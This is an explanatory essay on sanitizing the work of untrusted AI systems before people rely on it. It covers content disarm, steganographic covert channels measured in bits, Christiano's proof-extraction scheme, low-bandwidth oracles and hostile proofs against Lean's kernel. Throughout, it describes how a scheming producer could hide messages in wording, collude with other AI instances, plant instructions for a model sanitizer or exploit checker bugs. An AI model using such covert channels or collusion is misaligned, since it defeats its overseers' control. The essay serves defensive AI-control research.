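# Which kinds of AI work can be sanitized before people or other systems use it

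## What it means to sanitize an AI output

Sanitizing an AI output means transforming it, before anyone relies on it, so that only approved content passes. The producer is the system that writes the output, and the people who want the output do not fully trust that system. The sanitizer is the program, person or second AI model that transforms every output, whether or not anyone has found a fault in it. The user is whoever acts on the sanitized version, such as a manager or another piece of software, and never receives the original.

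The idea comes from computer security, where engineers have long had to open files from strangers. It is appealing for AI because sanitizing an output does not require finding what is hidden in it, and a capable system may be better at hiding things than its inspectors are at finding them.

Suppose a hospital asks an AI system which of eight bidders should supply its surgical gloves, and the system picks a firm called Norvane. It could give its answer as a two-page essay, as a table row with fixed columns for name, price, delivery time and defect rate, or as the name alone. The recommendation is the same each time, but the essay also contains hundreds of small decisions about wording and order, which can be counted in bits. A sanitizer that turns the essay into the row, or the row into the name, removes those decisions.

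### Detection, redaction and review

Sanitizing is different from detection, though people easily confuse the two. An antivirus scanner searches a file for malicious code and, if it finds none, passes the file on unchanged, so it only protects against attacks it can recognize. Similarly, a detector in a hospital's mailroom that missed a secret message in an essay would deliver the essay with the message still in it.

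Sanitizing an AI output protects its audience from the AI that produced it. In redaction, by contrast, the office releasing a report trusts the author and deletes secrets that the audience shouldn't see. A common mistake in both is to change how a document looks but leave its contents alone. In May 2005, the US military released a PDF about the death of the Italian agent Nicola Calipari at an American checkpoint, with opaque blocks over the sensitive passages. Readers recovered the text by copying and pasting it into a word processor.

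In a review, a person reads the output and judges it. A reviewer can catch problems that rewriting won't, such as an absurd price for gloves, but approved output keeps the producer's original wording, including anything harmful the reviewer missed. A person can also sanitize the output by rewriting the recommendation on a standard form.

Organizations that guard sensitive networks use all of these together. GCSB's *Content Filtering* (2025), a chapter of the New Zealand government's security manual, lists virus scans and manual inspection alongside two techniques that change the file. The first converts the file to another format, such as a Word document to a PDF or a spreadsheet to a plain file of comma-separated values. The second, which the manual calls sanitisation, removes active content such as scripts and keeps the rest of the file. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Guidelines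 for gateways* (2025) define that narrower operation as removing or altering active content "while leaving the original content as intact as possible". MITRE, an American research organization, also lists removing suspicious parts separately from converting the format.

The broad sense of sanitizing covers both stripping and conversion, but GCSB rates stripping as less secure. Stripping removes what the policy names from the producer's file and leaves the rest in place, as when macros are removed from an essay. Conversion starts from an empty file in a new format and usually loses whatever that format has no place for.

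### Taking a file apart and rebuilding it

Security engineers call the general method Content Disarm and Reconstruction, or CDR. A CDR tool takes apart an incoming file and builds a new one from only the elements its policy allows. It discards the rest without checking whether any of it is dangerous.

*On the Abuse and Detection of Polyglot Files* (2024) compares this approach with detection in a small test. A polyglot is a file that is valid in two formats at once, such as a photograph that also runs as a script. The researchers first wrote rules to spot foreign content in image files, which caught 82.08% of the polyglots. They then built ImSan, a tool that opens an image with an ordinary software library and writes to a new file only what a viewer needs to display the picture. ImSan disarmed all 392 image polyglots in a random sample, which the researchers confirmed by inspecting the resulting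 files by hand.

That comparison makes rebuilding look somewhat better than it should. The same team also trained a neural network to detect polyglots, and it was very close to perfect on its test set. But the team could not guarantee its performance on formats missing from the training data, and an attacker could evade it with a file too large for the network to process whole. ImSan works without any information about the foreign format. Still, 392 files is a small sample, and nobody in the study tried to defeat the tool. The team also advised running ImSan in isolation, because a malicious image could exploit a flaw in the imaging library when the library opens it. An AI model used as a sanitizer would be similarly exposed, because it would be the first to read any instructions the producer had planted in the text.

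The other standard example comes from web browsers. A site that displays comments from strangers has to accept some HTML, the markup language of web pages, and an attacker can put a script in a comment so that it runs in other visitors' browsers. An HTML sanitizer builds a new fragment using only the tags and attributes on a permitted list. Mozilla's *Goodbye innerHTML, Hello setHTML* shows this with a greeting inside a heading, followed by an image that carries a script set to run on a click. The sanitizer keeps the heading and its text and drops the image along with its script. Firefox 148, released on 24 February 2026 according to Web Platform DX's *Sanitizer API*, was the first browser with a standardized sanitizer of this kind built in.

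*Why the Sanitizer API is just setHTML()* (2025), by Braun, who helped write the API's specification, describes how older sanitizers worked. They parsed the HTML, removed the bad parts and turned the result back into text, which the browser then parsed again. The second parse could give a different result because the meaning of HTML depends on where it sits. For example, web.dev's *Safe DOM manipulation with the Sanitizer API* notes that a table cell makes sense inside a table but not inside an ordinary block of a page. Attackers wrote text that was harmless on the first parse and became a script on the second. The new function, setHTML(), parses the HTML only once, in the place where the content will go. Cleaning fails when the sanitizer and the user read the same text differently, which matters for AI work because a human clerk and a language model read a document very differently.

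### Allowed lists and blocked lists

A sanitizer can use an allowed list, which names what may pass and discards everything else, or a blocked list, which names what to remove and lets everything else through. Whoever writes either list will forget something, and the argument for allowed lists is that their omissions are less harmful and easier to notice. If an HTML sanitizer's allowed list omits a harmless tag, a page loses a feature and somebody complains. If its blocked list omits a dangerous tag, the tag goes through, and probably nobody notices until an attacker uses it. Blocked lists also become less complete over time because they don't cover new features of the language.

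Even a crude list of what to allow can work better than a list of what to block. The Australian Signals Directorate advises organizations to restrict the web domains that their networks can reach. It says that a list allowing every Australian address, or the thousand most popular sites, gives better security than relying only on a list of known malicious domains.

GCSB describes the same principle for single fields in documents: numeric fields hold only numbers, other fields keep to a defined character set, and lengths stay within limits. For its table row, the hospital could require that the name match one of the eight bidders, the price be a number with two decimals, and the delivery time be a whole number of days. Those conditions are a specification. If somebody adds a free-text column for remarks, the row can again include the essay.

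### What sanitizing can remove

Sanitizing AI work can remove hidden information, active content, and choices of form that the producer made to influence the reader.

Hidden information is content that a prepared reader can recover from an output but an ordinary reader cannot. The cryptographer Gustavus Simmons introduced the standard example in a 1984 paper. Two accomplices in separate cells want to plan an escape. They can write to each other only through the warden, who allows the letters on condition that he can read everything in them, so they must hide their plan in letters that he can read.

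*On The Limits of Steganography* (Anderson and Petitcolas, 1998) recounts the arms control problem behind the story. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted to place sensors in each other's nuclear facilities. A sensor was to transmit, for instance, the number of missiles without revealing their location, so each country had to study how the other's equipment might secretly transmit forbidden data.

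Simmons (1985), in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, describes the simplest form of this trick. Every message has two valid encrypted versions, and the monitoring country holds a key that decrypts either one into the same expected message. The intended receiver knows both secret encryption keys, works out which version the sender chose, and reads the choice as a 0 or a 1. Inspecting the decrypted message cannot reveal this hidden bit, because the message is the same either way. Simmons also shows that some digital signature schemes could carry as much covert information as open information.

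Almost every line of the hospital's essay offers the same opportunity. "Norvane can deliver by May" and "Norvane is able to deliver by May" mean the same thing to the hospital, but a reader who knows the code can take one as a 0 and the other as a 1. Anderson and Petitcolas imagine a writer whose word processor uses a secret key to compute one bit from each sentence and beeps when the bit is wrong. The writer would have to reword about half the sentences. A language model could easily do this rewording, which a prisoner would find tedious.

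A passive warden detects codes by reading the letters and raising the alarm if something looks wrong, while an active warden sanitizes every letter by altering it to destroy any code it might contain. Wartime postal censors sanitized by hand, deleting lovers' X's and shifting the hands of watches in shipments. Anderson and Petitcolas retell the story of a censor who changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased" in a telegram, which prompted the reply "is father dead or deceased?"

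How far an active warden can go depends on the material. Fisk, Fisk and colleagues (2003) built one for network traffic in *Eliminating steganography in internet traffic with active wardens*. Fidelity is how much of an original's content or function survives sanitizing, and the team looked for a level that users would still accept but that would destroy covert messages. Internet protocols have strict, published meanings that show what the receiving machine needs, so the team could eliminate certain hidden channels completely with high assurance. Los Alamos National Laboratory described a network built this way, in which all traffic passes through wardens that preserve the open communication and stop extraneous or ambiguous information. Images have no such strict meanings, and a warden can add noise to them only until people object. The hospital's table row resembles a network protocol because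 its meaning is strictly defined, while the essay is closer to an image.

Active content makes a receiving system do something. Familiar examples are macros in office documents and scripts in PDFs, and converting the essay to plain text removes both. But when the receiving system is an AI model, an ordinary sentence can act as a command. *Countermind* (2025), a proposed security architecture for language models, lists metadata, white text on a white background, and images as places where an attacker can put such sentences in a document. Converting the essay to plain text can leave these instructions in place, so it is not enough when a model will read the result. The bare name is safer because it must come from a list of eight bidders, which leaves no room for a command.

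Influence through form is harder to identify, and the Australian and New Zealand guidelines list no technique against it. The essay might give Norvane three warm paragraphs and its nearest rival half a sentence, or open with the one measure on which Norvane wins. Even if every statement were true, the essay could still push the hospital toward a conclusion. A table with fixed columns and the bidders in alphabetical order removes most of these devices, and nobody has to prove that the producer used them deliberately. Paraphrasing the essay would remove fewer of them, because emphasis and order can survive a change of wording.

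### What sanitizing cannot remove

Even a perfect rewriting preserves a false claim. If Norvane's gloves tear and the producer reports a low defect rate, the table will show that low rate, correctly formatted. The sanitizer is designed to preserve content, so it preserves a bad plan or a harmful design too. The producer can also cause harm by recommending the worst of the eight bidders, and no choice of format prevents this.

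Sanitizing can even make such errors harder to catch. A buyer who knew the glove trade might have seen that the reasons in the essay were weak, but the bare name comes with no reasons to check. A hospital that sanitizes heavily therefore needs an independent way to check the answer, such as testing a box of gloves.

Whether a kind of AI work can be sanitized depends on which outputs count as the same and what the user loses when one of them replaces the rest. Outputs are equivalent if the user would accept them as the same for the purpose at hand, and a normal form is the single agreed version that stands for all of them. A clerk who only has to address the purchase order can treat the essay, the row and the name as equivalent and use the name as the normal form, but a committee that must defend its decision to a losing bidder cannot. In Simmons's treaty problem, the monitoring country could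 not substitute its own encrypted version because the receiver would have rejected it as a forgery.

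## How much choice a correct answer leaves the system that writes it

Usually many outputs meet a specification, and the producer decides which one the user gets. The remaining choice is the freedom left after the sanitizer merges equivalent outputs. If N non-equivalent outputs meet the specification, the producer can steer what happens next by up to log₂ N bits. One bit is a choice between two options, and each further bit doubles the number of options. Measuring the remaining choice this way makes it possible to compare kinds of AI work as different as a proof and a contract.

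The formula comes from the study of programs that leak secrets. *Model Counting Modulo Theories* (2015) treats a program as a channel from a secret input to a visible output, and proves that the channel can carry at most the logarithm of the number of possible outputs. The same limit applies to an untrusted producer, because it can only send a message through its choice of which acceptable output to write.

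The logarithm gives the maximum leak, but the typical leak can be far smaller. *Quantifying Information Leak Vulnerabilities* (2010) describes a program that checks a 64-bit password and replies yes or no. If the password is random, the reply leaks only about 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁸ bits, because it is almost certain to be no. It leaks a full bit if both replies are equally likely. For AI work the maximum is the safer figure, because the producer decides how often each output appears.

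### Three cases

The hospital that is buying gloves might ask its producer for any of the following.

| Request | Acceptable outputs | Choice before rewriting | Choice after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lowest of eight different prices | 1 | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Ten given items, in any order | 3,628,800 | 21.8 bits | 0 bits, once sorted |
| One of eight equally good suppliers | 8 | 3 bits | 3 bits |

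A request for the lowest price has only one correct answer, so an AI system that must answer correctly has no choice about what to write. In practice, it usually has a few other options. If it may decline to answer, it can choose between two outputs, which lets it convey one bit of information. It can convey more by choosing when to answer, unless the sanitizer releases every answer after the same delay.

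Ten items can be listed in 10! different orders, so the choice of order can carry log₂ 10!, or about 21.8 bits. The order doesn't matter to the hospital, so the list can be sorted alphabetically, which removes all of those bits. But if the producer also chooses which ten items to list from twenty suitable ones, it has 184,756 possible selections, and about 17.5 bits remain after sorting.

Rewriting the answer can't remove the choice among the eight suppliers. The names aren't equivalent, because the hospital pays a different firm depending on the name, so a sanitizer that replaced one with another would be choosing the supplier itself. The hospital can remove these three bits only by changing the request. It could ask for every supplier that meets its conditions and then pick one at random. This works if somebody checks the suppliers that the producer left off the list, which is easy for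 eight firms but wouldn't be feasible for eight million.

N must count every output that the user's check would accept, including false ones. Suppose the clerk only checks that the price per box is between 3.00 and 6.99. That range holds 400 prices, so a producer willing to misstate the price gains another 8.6 bits. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) retells the classic version of this problem, which Butler Lampson published in 1973. A customer gives confidential data to a program, and the program's owner receives a copy of the bill. The program can hide some of the data in the exact amount billed. One remedy is for the customer to write the bill and the owner to accept or reject it. Similarly, the hospital can copy the price from Norvane's bid and ignore the producer's figure.

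### Normal forms

To use a normal form, somebody has to decide which outputs are equivalent and write a program that converts each output to the agreed version. If the program gives different results for equivalent outputs, the system that wrote them keeps some choice. A sorted list in which each firm can appear as "Ltd" or "Limited" still leaves the system one bit of choice per name. If the program gives the same result for outputs that aren't equivalent, the user loses information. When a sanitizer alphabetizes a list of wards ordered by urgency, the hospital loses the ranking it needed.

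As with allowed and blocked lists, users complain when they lose something but rarely notice when too much gets through. It is therefore worth testing a normal form by applying it to many outputs that should be equivalent and checking that the results match character for character.

### When a normal form isn't enough

An informal proposal from provably safe AI ranks the available methods by difficulty. It starts with outputs that are provably correct and provably unique, which leave no room for a hidden message. It then moves to outputs with symmetries, such as lists whose order doesn't matter, which sorting and similar steps can put into a normal form.

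Sometimes equivalence is clear but a normal form is too hard to compute. Under the proposal, the output then stays in a sealed system, and users can only ask it questions. For example, the producer might write next year's glove-ordering plan as a long, tangled program. The hospital never sees the program and only asks each week how many boxes to order. Programs that order the same boxes give the same replies, so the replies don't depend on how the code is written. The user has to prove that each permitted question gets the same answer from all equivalent programs. A question about the program's length would fail, because equivalent programs can have different lengths.

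The replies still reveal which of the non-equivalent plans the producer chose, and they reveal more about that choice each week. *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019) shows that for a certain class of interactive systems, the leak grows either logarithmically or linearly, and that an efficient algorithm can determine which. It interprets logarithmic growth as safe and linear growth as dangerous. Ignoring constants, a thousand exchanges would leak about 10 bits in the logarithmic case and about 1,000 in the linear one. A hospital that fixes the plan before the first question also limits the total leak, because the producer can't make a new choice every week.

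For most real problems, many acceptable outputs behave differently, and restricted access doesn't change that. The remaining option is to prove an upper limit on the number of distinct acceptable behaviours, which doesn't require an exact count. If there are provably at most 1,024, the producer's choice can carry at most 10 bits. The proposal would keep the flow of information to people, insecure computer systems and the synthesis of biological sequences very low. It suggests that about 2 bits a day may be acceptable, but that figure is a guess. Under such a limit, the hospital could take one recommendation among eight suppliers every day and a half. The producer could still send 730 bits a year, enough for about 90 characters of ordinary text.

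Many useful outputs have far too many acceptable versions for such a limit. The last method in the proposal is to push the producer toward the average of all correct behaviour, so that it picks among acceptable outputs roughly at random. The randomness has to come from a certified source outside the producer. The measure of success is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares how often the producer gives each output, p, with how often the average correct system would give it, q:

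D = Σ p log₂(p/q)

With eight equally good suppliers, the average correct system picks each of them one time in eight. A producer that does the same has a divergence of zero. The divergence rises to about 0.6 bits if the producer picks Norvane half the time and splits the rest evenly among the others, and to 3 bits, the full remaining choice, if it always picks Norvane. So the method limits favouritism even where it can't reduce the number of options.

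The proposal would do this with GFlowNets, a way of training neural networks to sample many good answers in proportion to a score instead of searching for the single best one. Its details are unfinished, and averaging over all correct essays or programs is much harder than averaging over eight firms. According to the discussion of the proposal, the method would also need more computation as the permitted leak approached zero. If about one bit per sentence gets through, a thousand sentences carry about a thousand bits. Long outputs may therefore get only a "not 1GB" guarantee. That could stop a producer from smuggling out a very large file, but a password or a short instruction is millions of times smaller and might still get through.

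Randomness has a more modest use that engineers could build now. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that would sit between an AI data centre and the outside world so that an inspector could check what the centre had been computing. Network traffic contains fields that the sender can set freely, such as the starting number of a connection, and a sender could use them to smuggle data past the inspector. The device overwrites these fields with random values. An active warden could instead compute each value by a fixed rule, which would give a normal form, but attackers could then predict the numbers and hijack connections. To generate each random value, the operator and the inspector each commit to a number before seeing the other's, then reveal both numbers and combine them, so neither side controls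 the result.

### Asking for a proof one bit at a time

In 2010, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described a way to run a dangerous AI under encryption and pass everything it produced through an automatic filter. His post, *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, observes that if a problem has only one correct answer and people can verify it, they can ask for that answer and look at the output only if it passes the check. If the problem has several correct answers, the AI can influence people by choosing which one to provide.

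Mathematical proofs are hard to sanitize because a computer can check whether a proof is valid, but a theorem has endless valid proofs. Christiano (2010), in *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, imagined a hostile genie that can prove the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture about prime numbers. A filter that lets through any valid proof isn't safe, since the genie could pick one that also encodes a threat. A filter that reports only whether the genie found a proof, and always reports after exactly ten minutes, lets out a single bit, but the user doesn't get the proof.

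Christiano's solution recovers the proof from many such bits. The user asks one genie for a proof of length 1, a new genie for one of length 2, and so on until one succeeds. Then the user asks whether there is a proof of that length beginning with 0, and continues one digit at a time. Suppose the valid proofs are 011, 101 and 110. A genie finds one that begins with 0. None begins with 00, so the proof begins with 01. None begins with 010, so the answer is 011. The user ends up with the shortest proof the genies can find, and the alphabetically first one of that length, even if a genie would have preferred to give 110.

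This takes about two questions for each digit. Christiano also described a faster method, which would need about 80 questions for a proof a trillion digits long. The user adds random conditions, each ruling out half of all possible proofs, until only one valid proof is likely to be left. The genie can then hand over the whole proof, because it has no other valid proof to choose. This proof is random rather than alphabetically first, but the genie has just as little control over which proof the user gets.

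The method works only if the genies don't withhold proofs. A genie can't give a false yes, because the filter accepts only an actual proof, but it can falsely report that it found none. Christiano assumed that each genie cares most about its own fate, and that the user frees it if it delivers a proof and destroys it if it doesn't.

Readers objected that the genies might coordinate by all settling on the first proof that contains a harmful message and answering no whenever a question would lead to a different proof. They wouldn't need to communicate, since similar systems in the same situation can predict each other's answers. If they succeed, they can jointly produce any valid proof they choose, so they regain the full log₂ N bits of choice.

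Christiano replied that coordination would require a genie to sacrifice itself. A genie that says no when it has a proof gets destroyed, and later genies cannot compensate it. If every genie puts its own release ahead of any later gain, each does better by answering honestly, even if they can all talk freely.

This reply is sound if its assumption holds, but the assumption is very strong. A genie might expect a successful accomplice to undo its punishment. It might also commit to cooperating before it knows whether it will have to make the sacrifice, as the researcher Wei Dai argued. Christiano eventually agreed with the critics and added a note to the post saying that the scheme "doesn't work at all". The scheme was meant to make it safe to use a system without trusting it, but it requires detailed knowledge of what that system wants.

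Asking for the first acceptable answer is still useful where somebody can check that the answer is first. The hospital could ask for the alphabetically first bidder that meets its conditions, then check that no earlier bidder meets them. But with a long proof, the user would have to rule out every shorter string of symbols, and the number of those doubles with each binary digit added to the proof's length.

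### Short answers from a fixed list

The user can keep the number of possible answers small instead of making the answer unique. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) studies an oracle, an AI that can only answer questions. The paper assumes that, in the worst case, the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and aims to escape, and at least one of its possible outputs would lead people to release it. The paper's low-bandwidth oracle can only choose from a list of answers that its users have judged safe in advance. In the most extreme version, the list contains only yes and no. A longer list might contain every message shorter than the shortest one that the users think could be dangerous.

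The list also tells the oracle most of what the question is. In one of their examples it contains the companies on a stock exchange, and the oracle has to name the one whose shares will do best over the next week. Its reward is

R = (|L| − r) / (|L| − 1)

where |L| is the number of companies on the list and r is the rank of the one it named. The best performer earns 1 and the worst earns 0. The hospital could use the same formula with its eight bidders if it had a way to rank their gloves afterwards.

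The reward has to be episodic, meaning the oracle maximizes only the reward for its next answer. An oracle that also maximized later rewards could give a series of answers that are each harmless but together form a dangerous message.

The same problem arises with two oracles. Suppose the users are confident that any 5-bit message is safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, so the answer takes 10 bits. They could ask one oracle for the first half and another for the second. Each oracle chooses among 32 messages, all of which the users may have good reason to trust, but the users will read one of 1,024 combinations, none of which they have examined. If they can't tell whether the first half is right until they have the second, both oracles can gain by each supplying half of a message that gets them both released.

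Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend breaking a question into parts that the users can verify separately. The users check the first part, reward the oracle and shut it down before asking for the next. This is better than Christiano's position because nobody has to guess whether an oracle would sacrifice itself for another. But it is much more restrictive, since many questions don't split into parts that anyone can check separately.

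An oracle limited to a list of safe answers can still influence events through the answer it picks. For example, if investors trust the oracle, naming a company can push up that company's shares and make the answer correct. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore advise against questions where the oracle can make an unlikely outcome likely just by naming it.

### When the answer changes the facts

Self-fulfilling answers are also a problem for the formula, because a question that seems to have one correct answer may have several. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which proposes an AI that only explains and predicts, warns that even a purely predictive system might be able to choose among several predictions that would each come true if made.

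*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) gives the example of a founder who asks an oracle how likely her startup is to succeed. Her investors will also read the answer. If the oracle announces 10%, funding stops and 10% turns out to be right. If it announces 90%, everyone works harder and 90% turns out to be right. An announcement of 80% would also be accurate, though only precariously. The oracle can therefore choose among three accurate answers, which amounts to about 1.6 bits of choice, and the answer it picks determines the company's future.

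Heitzig proposes to "remove the *choice* rather than the influence", since people ask the oracle in order to be influenced. The oracle reports a set of probabilities calculated by a fixed rule. The calculation starts with the probability of the outcome if the oracle gave no answer. It then adds the probability that would result if people acted on that value, and keeps adding the results of their reactions to every selection from the set until nothing new appears. Some extra mathematics covers cases where the process approaches a limit without reaching it. The result is the smallest set that stays correct whichever part of it people act on. Such a set always exists, and it is a single number when the answer has no effect on the outcome.

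This rule provides a normal form for a question with several correct answers, but it gives the founder a vaguer reply. The smallest set can also miss some of the self-fulfilling values, so Heitzig offers a variant that includes them all. The rule doesn't check the oracle's estimates of how people would react, so an oracle could still change the result by misreporting them.

Another approach is to leave the options in place and try to ensure that the system has no goal that using them would serve. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a predictor whose training never rewards it for the consequences of its answers. Its outputs should then depend only on its data, its initial assumptions and the type of model. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, such training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. Log₂ N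 measures what a producer could do, regardless of its goals, so a system like this could have many bits of remaining choice and never exploit them. But the user would have to trust the training, and the design is not yet complete. For example, the paper gives requirements but no finished algorithm for the step that separates facts from people's claims.

### Bits and harm

Schroeder de Witt argues that limiting the number of bits a system can send does not limit the harm if the system is strategic, meaning that it can reason about which information matters most. An ordinary faulty program leaks arbitrary fragments of a record, whereas a strategic one can use its only bit to reveal whether a person has a particular diagnosis or is likely to default on a loan.

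Suppose the producer has read the hospital's patient files to estimate how many gloves the hospital needs. It recommends Norvane if a certain politician is a patient and another firm if not. Anyone who knows the code can tell from the public contract award whether the politician is a patient. Although the sanitizer has reduced the whole essay to one name out of eight, the damage is the same as it would be without the sanitizer. A daily limit of 2 bits wouldn't have stopped this either.

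The two sides might not need to agree on the code beforehand. Schroeder de Witt points out that AI systems with shared knowledge of the world may pick the same obvious fact to send, much as two people who lose each other in a city may both go to the main station. Coordinating this way uses no bits, so the channel only has to carry the yes or no.

Schroeder de Witt gives three conditions, any one of which lets a limit on bits support a conclusion about harm:

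- The sender isn't strategic.
- The two sides don't share enough knowledge to settle on a harmful fact.
- The limit is smaller than the information in the most harmful fact available to them.

The last condition is often easy to meet when the harm requires a lot of data. For example, stealing the complete files of 10,000 patients at 2 bits a day would take longer than anyone could wait. The condition is very hard to meet when the harm requires only a single yes or no, because a fact that is equally likely to be true or false contains just one bit. The limit would have to be below one bit in total, and almost any useful answer leaves the system more choice than that.

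Some harmful choices, such as recommending the worst of the eight bidders, take effect no matter who reads them. Choices of wording usually have no effect unless a reader can decode them or the emphasis sways somebody. An essay with 300 interchangeable phrases can carry 300 bits, but those bits are harmless if nobody has the code. Researchers separately measure how much of the hidden information a particular reader can use.

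The hospital can therefore reduce the danger without removing any more bits. If it estimates the demand for gloves itself and never shows the producer the patient files, the name of a supplier can't reveal a diagnosis.

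## Mathematical proofs

Formal mathematics comes closest to full sanitizing. A proof checker is a program that accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from stated axioms, so a user who only needs to know that the theorem is true doesn't have to read the proof.

*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) uses as a test case the small theorem that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. A person writes this statement in Lean, a programming language that is also a proof checker. The producer supplies a proof, usually as a series of commands called tactics. Lean expands the tactics into a complete derivation, and a small program called the kernel checks each step. Neither the comments in the producer's file nor the way it found the proof affects the result.

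The person can then record only that the theorem holds. All valid proofs of the theorem are equivalent for this purpose, and the bare fact is their normal form. In Lean's logic, any two proofs of the same statement are also equal. As with Christiano's ten-minute filter, the producer controls at most one bit of what is recorded, by choosing whether to supply a proof. This holds even for an open question where the producer may prove either the statement or its negation. If the axioms are consistent, it can't prove both, so it can only choose whether to give the provable answer.

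The producer has more choice if it also decides which theorems to prove. A system that could solve all 100 problems on a list, but could choose which ten to answer, would have about 17 trillion possible selections, or 44 bits. In August 2026, OpenAI published ten results in mathematics and theoretical computer science with Lean proofs. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) points out that the company didn't report how many problems its model had attempted or how it had selected them. Users can remove this choice by fixing the list of problems in advance and publishing an outcome for each one, including the failures.

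### Checking a proof from a hostile source

The Lean manual distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are written to mislead. It counts unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. Tactics in a Lean file can run any code while Lean builds the file, so a hostile file could change how Lean interprets the theorem, add an unchecked theorem, or take over the user's computer. Honest collaborators need only look for the blue double check mark that the editor puts beside a proved theorem.

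For hostile proofs, the manual recommends a tool called comparator. The organization that develops Lean built it for competitions in which language models submit proofs. The user writes a challenge file, which contains the theorem and a placeholder where the proof should be. The producer submits a solution file with the same theorem and a real proof. According to the documentation, Lean's *Comparator*, the tool then does the following:

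1. It builds each file in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the producer's code can reach.
2. It exports the result of each build as plain data.
3. Outside the sandbox, it checks that the theorem, and every definition the theorem depends on, is identical in the two exports.
4. It checks that the proof uses only axioms on the user's list.
5. It runs the exported proof through the kernel again.

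Comparator uses the same approach as taking apart a suspicious file and rebuilding it. It avoids loading Lean's compiled files directly, because a specially crafted one could attack the program that opens it. The producer's code runs only inside a sandbox, and the final check uses the exported data.

The user still has to trust the challenge file and the libraries it imports, the sandbox, the kernel, and the computer they run on. If the user compiles the submission before running comparator, the submission may already have altered the challenge file by the time comparator runs.

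Some challenges also give the producer more choice by leaving a definition blank for it to fill in. One example in the documentation asks for a number and a proof that the number is greater than 37. The answer 38 passes, but so does any larger number, including one whose digits encode a message. Asking for the smallest such number would remove that freedom. Another example is meant to settle whether the Riemann hypothesis is true or false, but the producer can fill the blank with the hypothesis itself and prove that it is equivalent to itself. Comparator would accept this useless answer, so the documentation requires a further check on every blank, possibly by a person.

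### Extra axioms and faulty kernels

A producer could declare the theorem as an axiom and then cite it. This is easy to prevent because Lean can list every axiom a proof depends on. Ordinary mathematics in Lean needs only three standard axioms, and unfinished proofs are marked by a separate axiom in the list. Comparator rejects any proof that depends on an axiom the user hasn't permitted.

A fault in the kernel is more serious because every other check relies on the kernel. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture predicts that any positive whole number will eventually reach 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Kumar's file had no gaps that Lean could detect, but it depended on a bug in the kernel. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the file to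 a short proof of a contradiction and reported the bug. Lean's developers said they had a fix within an hour, in an account excerpted in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

According to the notes to Lean version 4.32.2 (2026), which contains the fix, a malicious program could make the kernel accept a proof of any statement, even when the user followed the recommended procedure with comparator.

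Comparator can also run a second kernel, nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote independently and which did not have this bug. However, Kumar's file passed a week-old version of nanoda because of a separate bug that had only just been fixed. The second kernel therefore protected only users who had updated it. It still made the attack harder, because the false proof had to exploit two unrelated bugs.

Lean (2026) had fixed a different kernel bug from the Collatz one on 22 July. Patrick Hulin found it with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, and it did not affect comparator. Version 4.33.0 of Lean (2026), released on 10 August, fixed several more, including one that did. A system that is good at finding proofs may also be good at finding faults in proof checkers, so the kernel has to withstand stronger attacks as these systems improve. One response is to have many kernels and test them together. Lean's Kernel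 Arena runs independent checkers on a shared set of tests. The downloadable set includes 140 tests that a checker should accept and 97 that it should reject.

Kumar was demonstrating a weakness and made little effort to hide it. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* reports that anyone who reviewed the file, including Anthropic's model Claude, could find the cheat. Reading the proof exposed an error that the kernel had missed, and users who keep only the fact that a theorem holds lose this protection. The same post describes a wager that within a year a false proof will pass both human and AI review. An easy precaution is to store every proof unread so that a corrected kernel can check it again later.

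### When the statement is wrong

Even a perfect kernel confirms only that a proof establishes the formal statement, not that the statement expresses the question people had in mind.

Kallel and El Louadi give an example from Flyspeck, the project that formally proved the Kepler conjecture about the densest way to pack equal spheres. The argument limits the density of a packing inside a ball of radius r to at most

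π/√18 + c/r

where c is a constant. The intended claim needs a single c that works for every packing. In 2017 a reader, Scharf, noticed that the argument allowed a different c for each packing, which is a weaker claim. The two versions differ only in the order of two phrases, "for every packing" and "there is a constant". Flyspeck was one of the most careful projects of its kind, and no proof checker would have flagged the difference.

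Kallel and El Louadi argue that no future tool can close this gap completely. A machine would need a formal version of an informal question before it could compare the question with a formal statement, and somebody would have to judge whether that version was faithful. A person therefore eventually has to read a formal statement and decide what it means.

Formal statements can be much shorter to read than their proofs. In OpenAI's August release, the proofs take up 20.6 megabytes and the statements 55.6 kilobytes, a ratio of 379 to 1. But the statement files also contain 218 new definitions, many of them for notions that mathlib, Lean's main library, already defines. Hundreds of people have worked on mathlib, whereas someone still has to check each new definition against the standard meaning. One of the ten results is a counterexample to Connes's rigidity conjecture about operator algebras.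 Its statement is only 223 lines long, but few people know both the mathematics and Lean well enough to judge it. Four weeks after publication, mathematicians were still disputing whether the objects OpenAI had constructed met one of the conjecture's conditions.

Kallel and El Louadi contrast this with May 2026, when an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, a problem in geometry. On the same day, five mathematicians published a version that they had checked and rewritten. The records of the August release list only an AI agent as reviewer. Two cases from one company can't show that the lack of expert readers caused the dispute, and the Connes result may be harder to judge. Whatever caused the dispute, a producer that writes its own definitions is writing part of the specification that its work must meet, so it is safer for people to write the statement themselves and to use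 library definitions wherever they exist.

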